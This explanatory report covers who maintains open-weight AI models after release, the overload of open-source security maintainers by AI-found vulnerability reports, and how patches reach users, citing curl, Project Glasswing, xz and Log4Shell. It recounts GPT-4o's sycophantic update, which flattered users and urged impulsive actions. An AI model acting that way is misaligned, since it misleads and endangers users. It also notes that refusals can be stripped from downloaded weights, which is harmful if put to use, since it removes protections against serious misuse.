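# Who bears the safety maintenance burden for open-weight models after release

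## What needs upkeep after a model is released, and who could do it?

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss, is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on computers its developer controls, and people use it through an app, a website or a programming interface. Both kinds have faults that appear after release. For example, a chatbot may encourage a user's harmful impulses, or the software that runs it may let an intruder in. Safety maintenance means finding, reporting and repairing such faults, retesting the model, and getting the repair into use.

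One company can do nearly all the upkeep for a closed model, but with open weights the work is spread across people who have mostly never met. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that open release shifts the burden of managing risk to downstream users and communities. They work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so the statement comes partly from a developer that shifts this burden to others. They do not settle who is responsible for a model that someone other than its developer has modified to do harm.

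### What a download contains

A language model converts text into numbers and runs them through layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers in that arithmetic that are set during training. gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025, has 116.8 billion weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they take up 60.8 gibibytes (about 65 gigabytes), which fits on a portable drive.

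A model's weights can't run without other files. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) count a model as open-weight only if the developer also supplies the tokenizer, a full description of the architecture and enough code to run it. The tokenizer splits text into fragments from a fixed list, which has 201,088 entries for gpt-oss, and gives each fragment a number. A chat template puts the conversation in the format used in training, with markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. These markers matter for safety because OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank conflicting instructions by their source, with the developer's above the user's. OpenAI warns that the model will not work correctly in any other format on its *gpt-oss-120b* page at Hugging Face, a model hub (a site that hosts and distributes model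 files).

Loading code reads these files and does the arithmetic. It often comes from separate software projects such as Transformers, vLLM or Ollama, whose own maintainers review changes and issue releases. The model card describes what the model is for and how it did in tests. OpenAI preferred the name "model card" to "system card" because other people would build the systems.

Any of these pieces can have a fault, and how hard it is to fix depends on which piece it is in. A corrected chat template is a short text file, but corrected weights may require another 65-gigabyte download. A vulnerability in Ollama is for Ollama's maintainers to fix, and OpenAI has no authority over them.

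People also make new models, called derivatives, from a release by fine-tuning, merging or quantising it. Fine-tuning continues the training on new data, usually to suit the model to one task. Some fine-tuners publish only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that users load on top of the original. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, without new training data. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. At 16 bits per weight, gpt-oss-120b would fill about 234 gigabytes, but OpenAI stored most of the weights at 4.25 bits so that the model fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI applied this compression during the last phase of training and ran its tests on the compressed version. Someone else who compresses a model after its release may not test the result at all. By September 2025 the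 Hugging Face page already listed dozens of derivatives.

### Five jobs, and a company that did them all

Safety maintenance consists of five jobs: finding a flaw, reporting it to someone who can act on it, making a repair, distributing the repair, and retesting the model. Retesting is necessary because any change, including the repair, can introduce a new fault.

In April 2025 OpenAI went through nearly the whole list within a week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's tests before launch had missed this. Its standard evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried the update liked it,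 and no test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

So OpenAI found the problem after release, by watching usage and user feedback for two days. Late on Sunday it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places before every conversation, as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, none of whom had to install anything to get the fix.

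OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b a little over three months later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two releases. OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o release but could not have reversed the release of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI warned in the model card that attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b and that the company would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. The comparison is a little uneven, since GPT-4o had a real flaw and the recall of gpt-oss-120b is hypothetical, but it does show which form of release a developer can reverse.

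OpenAI could have taken the files down and published a better version. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends both, because halting downloads slows the spread of a harmful model and a safer replacement makes the old one obsolete sooner. But a replacement works only for people who switch to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, says that whoever hosts a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt one.

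### What a fixed version is worth

OpenAI cannot recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model. It also cannot alter them, which is what many users want. By contrast, OpenAI sent a flawed update of GPT-4o to everyone, then sent the fix through the same channel a few days later. It conceded that it had not announced the update proactively.

Michaelov and colleagues describe how such changes affect research. On a test of identifying prime numbers, results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Both GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available, so nobody can rerun the test on them. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. DeepSeek had used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 for several successive versions of its model. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to verify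 that the model it was serving was the one in its safety documents.

A clinic or a bank that downloads a model and tests it can run the same weights next year. But Michaelov and colleagues point out that numerical precision, hardware and software versions also affect a model's behaviour, and they advise researchers to keep their own copy in case the original disappears. Still, this stability gives careful users a sound reason to hesitate over a safety fix, because they would have to replace a version they have tested with an untested one and repeat the tests.

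### Three kinds of flaw

How much of the work anyone can do after release depends on what has gone wrong.

Some flaws are unsafe code or files, which are ordinary computer security problems. A patch (a change that repairs a known flaw) can fix them completely, but distributing patches is the harder part. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracks Ollama servers exposed to the internet and examines five vulnerabilities that Ollama's maintainers had already fixed. Of the addresses running a version older than the fix, between 0.43% and 2.90% upgraded in place during the observation period, and between 30% and 65% disappeared from view for unknown reasons. For each vulnerability, at least 882 new addresses appeared with software that was already out of date. An old version number shows that the owner had not installed the fix, but it does not prove that an attacker could get in.

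Harmful or unreliable behaviour is harder to fix than a bug in code, because it arises from billions of weights together rather than from a single faulty line. Examples include GPT-4o's sycophancy and a model's willingness to help with requests that its safeguards (training or added filters meant to prevent harmful output) should have blocked. The developer can train the model further, which usually makes the behaviour rarer without ending it, or work around it with a new system prompt or a filter. Anyone who runs the model can switch off the prompt or filter, but the UK AI Security Institute still thinks such additions are worth releasing because they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated abusers and give product builders a starting point.

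Much of the upkeep is retesting, because a safety test covers only one version of one model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a model that passed its tests may have derivatives that would have failed, and that no mechanism exists to evaluate them before people use them. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts after any material change in training data, training method, architecture, access to tools or mode of release. Every fine-tuner changes the training data, but few have the developer's test suite or staff.

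Dangerous capability is the knowledge or skill that would help someone commit serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Training a model to refuse requests for such help leaves the capability in place, and users can strip the refusals out. For that reason, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, does not treat refusals as a durable safeguard. Developers therefore have to judge a model's dangerous capability before they release it. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and its internal safety group concluded that even then the model fell short of the company's "High" risk level. Thinking Machines stripped the refusals from its own model, Inkling, and found that it offered nothing beyond what other downloadable models already offered. In both cases the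 company that wanted to release the model made the final judgement, although Thinking Machines also brought in four outside testers.

If such a judgement proves wrong, no patch can fix it. Tse and colleagues say the response must then move from the model to its surroundings. If the danger is the model's hacking skill, that would mean repairing the systems it could attack. That work falls to people who may never have used the model.

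### Who can still change what

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) divides the field into model providers, adapters who fine-tune models, hosting services and application developers. The organisation, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies and civil society groups, had at first written guidance only for providers. Its *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models* explains that it widened the scope because each of the four groups has some access to the technology and some control over it. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the widely used open-source website system Drupal, divides the field similarly and argues that whoever controls a decision should answer for it.

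Two of these roles need splitting when the subject is maintenance. A hub that distributes model files has different powers from a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access. A redistributor, who republishes someone else's model, often in compressed form, is not a fine-tuner because they don't retrain it.

| Actor | What it can still change after release | What it cannot reach |
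|---|---|---|
| Developer | Publish corrected weights or a new template; update the model card; withdraw the download | Copies on other people's machines |
| Model hub | Check uploaded files; display origin and warnings; restrict or remove downloads | Copies that people have stored or posted elsewhere |
| Fine-tuner | Rebuild its derivative from a corrected base model (the release it started from) and retest it | The base model; older copies of its own derivative |
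| Redistributor | Compress the corrected version and replace the old files | Copies that people have already taken |
| Hosting company | Swap the version it serves; add filters; cut off a customer | Anyone who runs the model elsewhere |
| Product builder | Choose the version; limit data and tools; require human approval; keep logs | The same model in other products |
| User | Install an update or decline it, when running the model directly | The choice of model inside someone else's product |

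One organisation often fills several of these roles. A hosting company regains much of the central control that open release gives up. If it serves gpt-oss-120b to a thousand customers, it can replace the model for all of them in a day, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Those customers therefore can't rely on the version staying fixed. Abraham and Bucknall scored seven hosting companies and found that the main gap in disclosure concerned changes such as quantisation and updates to the underlying model.

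The product builder can often prevent harm without repairing the model. In one of Buytaert's examples, an AI agent proposes to delete an article from a website. The website's software determines whether the agent may do so, whether an editor can undo the deletion, and whether a record remains. Such safeguards greatly reduce the harm from a flaw in the model's behaviour. They do little against someone who downloads the weights to misuse them, because that person chooses which safeguards to use.

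### The comparison with open-source code

Open-source developers have long been unable to recall their code, which anyone may copy and change, but maintainers have developed routines for issuing fixes. Buytaert writes that when someone privately reports a vulnerability in Drupal, the project's security team keeps it confidential while preparing a fix. The team then publishes the new release with an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade, though it cannot force them to. Drupal's case suggests that a project can organise maintenance without being able to recall copies, provided that people downstream know where to look for fixes and have some reason to install them.

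These habits work less well for copies that are developed separately. Such copies, called forks, are the closest software equivalent of fine-tuned models. *Did You Forkget It?* (2025) reports on forks that still contained vulnerabilities that were already public and had been fixed in a related copy of the code. Many would have been easy to fix, but the researchers say the forked projects had too few people to do it. A programmer can often copy the corrected lines into a fork within an hour, but it is much less clear that a fine-tuner can transfer a correction from one set of weights to another.

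## Who does the security work in open-source software, and have support programmes relieved them?

Even when a security flaw in open-source software is easy to fix, somebody, often a volunteer, has to check the report, write the patch and publish it. Programs that run open-weight models, such as Ollama, depend partly on these volunteers, who fix the code but don't change a model's weights or behaviour.

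One of the best-documented projects is curl, a program and code library for moving data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg founded it almost thirty years ago and still leads it. He estimates that it has thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and online services. No company owns curl, but customers who buy support pay Stenberg and some colleagues to work on it. Most projects have far less help. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk in which Stenberg put the median number of maintainers per project at one.

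### One report, from inbox to advisory

People report suspected vulnerabilities in curl through HackerOne, a website for such reports, where only the sender and curl's security team can read the report. In September 2025, when Stenberg described the process in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, the team had seven members and received three or four reports a week. A team member replied within an hour on average.

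The team then decided whether the report was true and how much it mattered, a step known as triage. Members ran the sender's test code to reproduce the fault, asked questions and discussed what an attacker could do with it. They took most reports no further, because these described either nothing wrong or an ordinary bug that did not affect security. Triage took hours to several days and usually occupied several people.

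If the flaw was real, the team and the sender agreed on a severity (low, medium, high or critical) and drafted a patch. curl cannot keep a patch secret for long, because its automated tests run on public code. For a low or medium flaw, the team published the patch without mentioning security, then let it mature until the next release, at most eight weeks away. For a high or critical flaw, the team withheld the patch until about 48 hours before the release.

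Meanwhile the team wrote an advisory listing the affected versions and the changes that introduced and fixed the flaw. The team also assigned the flaw a CVE number, an identifier from a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. About a week before the release, it privately warned the makers of open-source operating systems so they could prepare their own updates. On release day it published everything, including the original report.

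The figures for how much labour handling security reports takes are estimates. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body under the Linux Foundation, spoke of two to eight unbudgeted hours per report. In slides from October 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg gives "hours to days per issue" for triage and adds that the fix is usually quick. If the same is true of other projects, a tool that writes patches saves maintainers less time than one that reliably identifies which reports matter.

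### What maintainers say about the job

Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers on behalf of its customers and now belongs to the software firm Sonar, surveyed maintainers for several years. In 2024, 60% of those who answered were unpaid. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* summarises an earlier round, in which 22% had quit a project and another 36% had considered it. They most often blamed competing demands on their time (54%), loss of interest (51%) and burnout (44%), while 38% said that the pay was too low to make the work worthwhile, up from 32% in the previous survey. Pay was not the main complaint in these figures, although Tidelift had a commercial interest in showing that maintainers needed money.

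The most recent large survey, the Linux Foundation's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, was published on 20 October 2026 and covered 234 contributors and maintainers. Among maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors, 63% named burnout as a concern and 60% named the quality of contributions. Only some respondents run projects that large, so chance could easily account for the three-point gap. The differences in workload are clearer. Among maintainers of large projects, 69% saw more contributions than before, compared with 59% of all maintainers, and 64% said reviews now took longer.

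Respondents also estimated that a quarter of incoming code changes were low-quality AI output, or "slop". Rudra (2026) points out in *Red Hat Funded a Report* that this figure is an estimate by 111 people, not a count. The Linux Foundation recruited respondents through its own newsletters and social media and through partners, including the report's sponsor, Red Hat, so people who maintain a small project alone and follow none of these channels were less likely to take part. The survey also mainly covers code submitted to projects. Handling vulnerability reports is separate work, though in a small project the same person does both.

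### Heartbleed and xz

In two well-known cases, much of the internet relied on a project with too few people.

OpenSSL is a code library that encrypts web traffic. One of its features, the heartbeat, lets a computer check that a connection is still alive by sending a short message, stating its length, and asking for it back. Versions released from March 2012 did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to that byte in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the server's secret keys. When researchers made the flaw public in April 2014, under the name Heartbleed, around half a million trusted websites were vulnerable.

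One OpenSSL developer had reviewed the faulty change and missed the error. The project had a single full-time developer and took in about $2,000 a year in donations, plus some income from contracts. Some of the richest companies in the world used the library, and almost none paid for its upkeep. More reviewers might still have missed the bug, but few people were looking because the project had so little money.

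xz is a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin had maintained it largely alone for years when an account named Jia Tan began sending useful patches in late 2021. In 2022 other accounts, which investigators suspect belonged to the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over control. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited his ability to care for xz, and that it was an unpaid hobby. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including the right to publish releases.

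In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems it would have let the attacker run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a server remotely. Most of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data, and the instructions that activated it were in the release archive but not in the public code repository. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long, investigated, and reported the backdoor on 29 March. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few stable ones.

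Heartbleed was an accident that one overstretched reviewer missed, whereas the xz attacker deliberately used a maintainer's exhaustion to gain access. Finding the maintainer a helper, the obvious remedy, also carries a risk. The xz attacker, Jia Tan, was such a helper and did more than two years of mostly useful work before the attack. A grant might have paid Collin or a second reviewer, but someone would still have had to decide whom to trust.

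### From false reports to too many real ones

Until recently, finding a vulnerability took skill and time, which limited how many reports a project received. Language models removed that limit before they were good at finding vulnerabilities. In May 2025, curl received a report of a serious flaw in its handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol, that included a debugging session. The supposedly faulty function did not exist, and the debugging session was fake. Stenberg told the audience that he had wasted far too much time on it.

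curl paid between $500 and $10,000 for confirmed vulnerabilities, and Stenberg suspected that this attracted people who pasted in whatever a chatbot gave them. According to Brockmeier, he estimated that one report in six had once been valid, and that this had fallen to one in 20 or 30. He asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned people, and they could open new accounts the next day. In January 2026 curl ended the payments.

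Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* recounts that curl left HackerOne, returned a month later without the payments, and soon stopped having a problem with false reports. It is unclear whether ending the payments was the reason. Early in February Stenberg thought it might not make much difference, and AI models were improving quickly in the same months. Poireault (2026) reports in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* that Robinson dates the change across open source to the spring of 2026, when AI companies gave selected users access to models that were much better at finding vulnerabilities.

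Better security reports increased maintainers' workload, because a detailed and mostly correct report needs proper study, whereas nonsense can sometimes be rejected in minutes. By May 2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the reports took up almost all his working days, that he was working more than ever before, and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. He was also worried about his teammates.

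The rate of reports kept rising. On 14 October curl published a release that fixed 22 vulnerabilities, weeks ahead of schedule because one of them was serious. The following week curl received about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg's newsletter *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. At Robinson's figure of two to eight hours each, ten reports would take 20 to 80 hours every day. OpenSSL's security inbox also went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70, and Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people were finding the same flaws with the same tools and reporting them.

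Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that AI-generated security reports are usually accurate, so following the common advice to ignore them would leave users exposed. He notes that curl's licence gives no guarantees and no law forces the team to fix flaws, though he and a few others have contracts to supply secure releases to paying customers. The team also can't simply refuse to deal with minor flaws, because if it declines to give a real vulnerability a CVE number, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will assign one.

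Since 26 October 2026, curl has required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public and has kept its private channel for serious ones. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, hopes that outsiders will help to assess reports, check patches and write advisories. He concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws and says he sees no way to avoid it. Overload at curl has therefore already reduced users' protection. The reduction is probably small, since only two of about eighty vulnerabilities confirmed in the five years to 2025 were rated higher than medium.

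### Project Glasswing's backlog

Among sources with public figures, Project Glasswing has produced the most valid reports. Anthropic, an American AI company, started it in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. About fifty partner organisations used the model to scan their own software, while Anthropic scanned open-source projects. Anthropic began publishing running totals on 22 May. Coopersmith (2026) passed these on in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, and noted that "disclosed" means reported to maintainers, not made public. The latest count (Anthropic, 2026) runs to 2 November.

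| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Reports sent without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share was low in May partly because Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw's details, and many of the reports were still within that period. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives two more reasons. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for the patch and may miss it. They are also overloaded, and some asked the company to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average excludes flaws that had not yet been patched.

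Timing explains less of the November figure. By then, every report from before 22 May was more than five months old. Even if all 629 known patches had gone to those 1,596 early reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known fix. The exact proportion is uncertain because Anthropic has since removed some duplicate and withdrawn findings from its totals and may have missed some unannounced fixes. But the backlog is growing. Between the May and November counts, Anthropic's total of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and its total of patches by about three.

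Anthropic also has a backlog. By November, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms judged 94% of those real, but fewer than a third of the confirmed flaws had been reported to maintainers through this process. Anthropic sent the remaining reports directly, sometimes because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Across both routes, maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports, and more than 1,400 remained unanswered.

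Companies fix their own code faster than open-source projects do. Anthropic says that in three weeks its business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. It says companies are faster largely because their staff can change the code directly, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and private reporting.

In June 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on his blog Schneier on Security, that almost nothing had been patched. He found "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Much of what puzzled him can be explained by overloaded maintainers and by how recently the flaws had been reported. Keeping an unpatched flaw secret is also normal practice, since publishing it would help attackers, but it leaves outsiders unable to check most of the findings.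 Anthropic partly addresses this with a public ledger containing a digital fingerprint of each finding. Once it publishes the details, anyone can confirm that they match the fingerprint, though a match does not show that the flaw was serious.

Some of Schneier's suspicion had a basis. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ledger with the headline totals after about five months and found that the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, while the headline total was 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but the comparison uses Anthropic's own data. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, explaining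 in *About this dashboard* (2026) that many reported findings were duplicates.

curl's experience helps to explain how a finding can be real and still not be worth much. In October one of its maintainers enrolled the project in OSS-Scanner, a related Anthropic service, and on 5 November a single email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts. Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three were not even bugs, and in one case the suggested change would have created the very vulnerability that it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports identified something to fix, but only five identified a security problem, and many of the faults were ones that no user had ever run into.

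The team needed days to reach these verdicts, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed on 18 November. Some reports came with a patch that was almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through an overlong explanation and write the fix. Stenberg said it was reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

### What the support programmes have bought

In May Stenberg admitted he was jealous of projects that had once shipped a disastrous bug, because some of them then got the money to hire engineers. This is roughly what happened to OpenSSL. Within three weeks of the Heartbleed bug, the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, and thirteen technology companies soon pledged $3.9 million to it over three years. It paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code, and OpenSSL published a security policy and a release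 plan the same year. The programme made a lasting improvement to one project's staffing, but it did not permanently relieve the burden, as the growth of OpenSSL's inbox in 2026 shows.

OpenSSF took over this role in 2020 and works more broadly, on training, tools and shared standards as well as grants. In 2022, after the Log4Shell flaw alarmed governments, it helped draw up a plan that would have cost about $150 million over two years. Companies initially pledged $30 million. These figures don't measure how much was spent or how many flaws were fixed.

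Large funding totals can also give a misleading picture of who gets the money. The Linux Foundation, which houses hundreds of projects and does much more than security work, took in $292 million in 2024. The Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsors, took in $2.4 million. Zorz (2026) reports both figures in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*.

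When Project Glasswing began, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using its models, according to *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026). It also gave $2.5 million in cash to OpenSSF and its sister project Alpha-Omega, and $1.5 million to Apache, which was more than 60% of a year's income for Apache. The cash can pay people to deal with the flaws that the credits help find, but the credits were worth up to 25 times as much. Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, expects AI to help with repairs too, and says that a leading Linux developer found some AI-written patches "pretty good".

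Alpha-Omega's design addresses the shortage most directly. Microsoft and Google funded its launch in 2022, and since May 2026 it has paid for Security Engineers in Residence. These engineers work inside an open-source community, where they check reports before they reach a maintainer, help write fixes and coordinate releases. By late 2026 there were 26 engineers in 11 communities, including Rust, PHP, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel, and Alpha-Omega had extended their initial six-month engagements by another six months.

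Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* projects that the engineers will validate, triage or remediate about 7,300 findings over six months. Alpha-Omega extrapolated this number from what the engineers reported in two-week surveys and did not audit it. The total also counts a finding that an engineer dismissed after a quick look the same as one that took a week to repair, so it does not show how many flaws the money fixed.

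Drupal offers firmer evidence. Between June and October 2026, with engineers paid through this programme, it published 256 security advisories, more than in the previous thirty months combined. Because an advisory normally comes with a corrected release, the count is a reasonable proxy for repairs. The figure comes from the Drupal Association, which received the funding. AI tools were also finding more flaws in those months, so some of the increase would have come anyway. Still, a volunteer team could hardly have handled that increase alone. The advisories do not show whether the volunteers now have less work than before, or only less than they would have had without help.

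GitHub and Microsoft tried a narrower form of support in a pilot with MDASH, Microsoft's AI system for finding vulnerabilities. Six projects received 99 checked reports, an average of 16.5 each. Checking reports in advance spares maintainers most of the false ones, which used to be the main complaint at curl. It helps less with a large number of true reports, because the vulnerabilities still have to be repaired.

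Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which began as a fund in 2022, uses public money to contract developers for maintenance without waiting for a vulnerability report. Companies depend on this work but rarely pay for it. It includes improving tests, updating old code and writing documentation. By late 2024 the agency had committed more than €23 million to about 60 projects, and curl was among the first. The maintenance may prevent flaws, but nobody can count how many. Despite the funding, curl received the flood of reports in 2026.

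Companies announced at least five more programmes within about two months in 2026, and the US government launched Gold Eagle to receive vulnerability reports and coordinate fixes. Some of these companies serve their own customers first. Lightwell, which IBM and Red Hat have backed with $5 billion, focuses on versions of open-source packages that Red Hat's business customers use. This may protect those customers well without reducing the number of messages volunteers have to answer.

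So far, the programmes appear to have got more flaws fixed where they placed skilled people inside a project, but they do not appear to have relieved maintainers in general. Reports of flaws were still increasing in the autumn of 2026, and burnout was the top concern in large projects, which sponsors notice first. Maintainers might be much worse off without the programmes, and the newest had run for only a few months. Researchers would need to measure how many hours volunteers spend on security before and after help arrives to settle the question.

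Maintainers disagree with sponsors about what kind of help they need. In July Jeremy Stanley argued on a security mailing list that outside consultants were the wrong kind, because only people who already know the code can judge a vulnerability report, and they are busy with routine maintenance. Stanley wanted newcomers to take over those dull daily tasks so that experienced maintainers could deal with security. The xz attack is a reason not to give newcomers access to publish releases too quickly, but most routine work does not require that access.

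In *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, a reply to Stanley, Allbery (2026) doubts that newcomers will come. Many people maintain software because they enjoy it, and urgent security work is among the parts they enjoy least. Large projects can hire staff, but a volunteer with a full-time job and no spare evenings cannot do more in return for a small grant. The offer would have to be large and secure enough for that person to quit the job, and Allbery thinks it almost never is.

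## How do software fixes reach users, and where do they stall?

A published patch protects the people running the software only after they install it. Most modern software consists largely of code from other projects, so a fix often has to pass through several of them before it reaches the person running the finished product. This is also true of the programs that run open-weight models, but not of the weights themselves.

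### From a patch to a running program

Suppose a company builds a chatbot on an open-weight model. Its programmers load the model with the Transformers library, which uses other libraries such as NumPy, a package for arithmetic on large tables of numbers. These libraries are all dependencies. NumPy is an indirect one, because the company never chose it and may not know it is there. A flaw in any of them can become a flaw in the chatbot.

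When NumPy's maintainers fix a flaw, they publish the corrected code under a new version number. Many projects use three-part numbers, in which a change to the last part, say from 2.17.0 to 2.17.1, usually means a small repair that should break nothing. A change to the first part means that programs written for the old version may stop working. Users can tell from the number whether they have the fix and roughly how hard it will be to install.

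The maintainers then upload the release to a package registry, a public store of code that programmers' tools download automatically. Python has PyPI, JavaScript has npm and Java has Maven Central. The registry usually makes the release available within minutes. Registries also keep most old versions, including vulnerable ones, because deleting a version would break every program that still depends on it.

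A program's dependency file lists the libraries it needs and the versions it will accept. If the file accepts a range of versions, the programmers' tools can pick up a fix to a library the next time they build the program. If it names one exact version, the program doesn't get the fix until somebody edits the file. Naming an exact version also keeps a project from installing a malicious release, such as the one with the xz backdoor, on the day it appears.

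Someone has to find out that a fix exists and that it matters. A CVE number, such as CVE-2021-44228, lets software makers, governments and scanning tools refer to the same flaw. The security advisory lists the affected versions, the flaw's severity on a scale from 0 to 10, the release that repairs it, and what to do in the meantime.

Automatic update requests make it easier to act on an advisory. GitHub's Dependabot, for example, compares a project's dependency file with a database of advisories and proposes an edit that raises the version number. The project's tests run on the proposal, and a programmer accepts or rejects it. A project without tests or an active maintainer benefits little.

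Buyers of a finished product usually can't see its dependency file, but they can use a software bill of materials, which lists the product's components and their versions. A hospital that keeps these lists can find out in a few minutes which of the products it runs contain a flawed library. It still has to wait for each product's maker to release a new version.

### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free Java library that programs use to keep a record, or log, of what they do. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintain it. From 2013, Log4j treated certain text in a log message as an instruction to fetch something from another computer. Programs often log what strangers type, such as a username, so an attacker could type one of these instructions and make the server download and run harmful code.

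An engineer at Alibaba privately reported the Log4j flaw on 24 November 2021. It became public on 9 December, with the nickname Log4Shell and the maximum severity score of 10. According to ITPro's *A concerning number of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable four years on*, attackers made nearly a million attempts to exploit it within 72 hours. Apache had released a fix by 10 December, but it was incomplete, and careful users had to update again for each of three more releases that month.

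Many of the people at risk had never heard of Log4j, because it came inside other software. An online shop might use a search package that uses a database connector that uses Log4j. Java programmers commonly specify exact versions of the packages they use, so the connector's maintainers first have to switch to the fixed Log4j and publish a new release. The search package's maintainers then have to adopt that release and publish their own before the shop can update in the normal way. One inactive project in the chain holds up everyone who depends on it. The shop's programmers can often override the chain and require the fixed Log4j directly, but they have to know that their software includes Log4j, and the connector may be untested with the new version.

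Wetter and Ringland of Google (2021) traced these dependency chains in *Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability*. Log4j was more than one level down in over 80% of the affected packages, and five levels down in most. By 19 December they had counted over 17,000 vulnerable packages in Maven Central, about 4% of the registry, and a quarter of them had a fixed version. For earlier critical flaws in Java packages, they found that only 48% of affected packages had ever received a fix.

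Four years after the Log4j flaw was discovered, people were still downloading vulnerable versions. Sonatype, which runs Maven Central and sells tools for managing open-source components, counted 299,643,258 Log4j downloads in 2025, of which 13%, or about 39 million, were vulnerable (*Log4j in 2025*, 2025). Across the ten countries that ITPro lists, the share ranged from 8% to 29%, with India's the highest. SC Media's *vulnerable instances of log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* reports earlier Sonatype figures of 40% in 2022 and 13% almost three years after the discovery, so the share has apparently stopped falling.

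These figures count downloads, although SC Media describes them as installations. They don't show how many systems an attacker could enter, because an automated system may download the same library many times a day, and some programs that contain the old Log4j never log text entered by outsiders. But the downloads are evidence that many dependency files still specify a version with a well-known flaw, even though the safe one is free and in the same registry.

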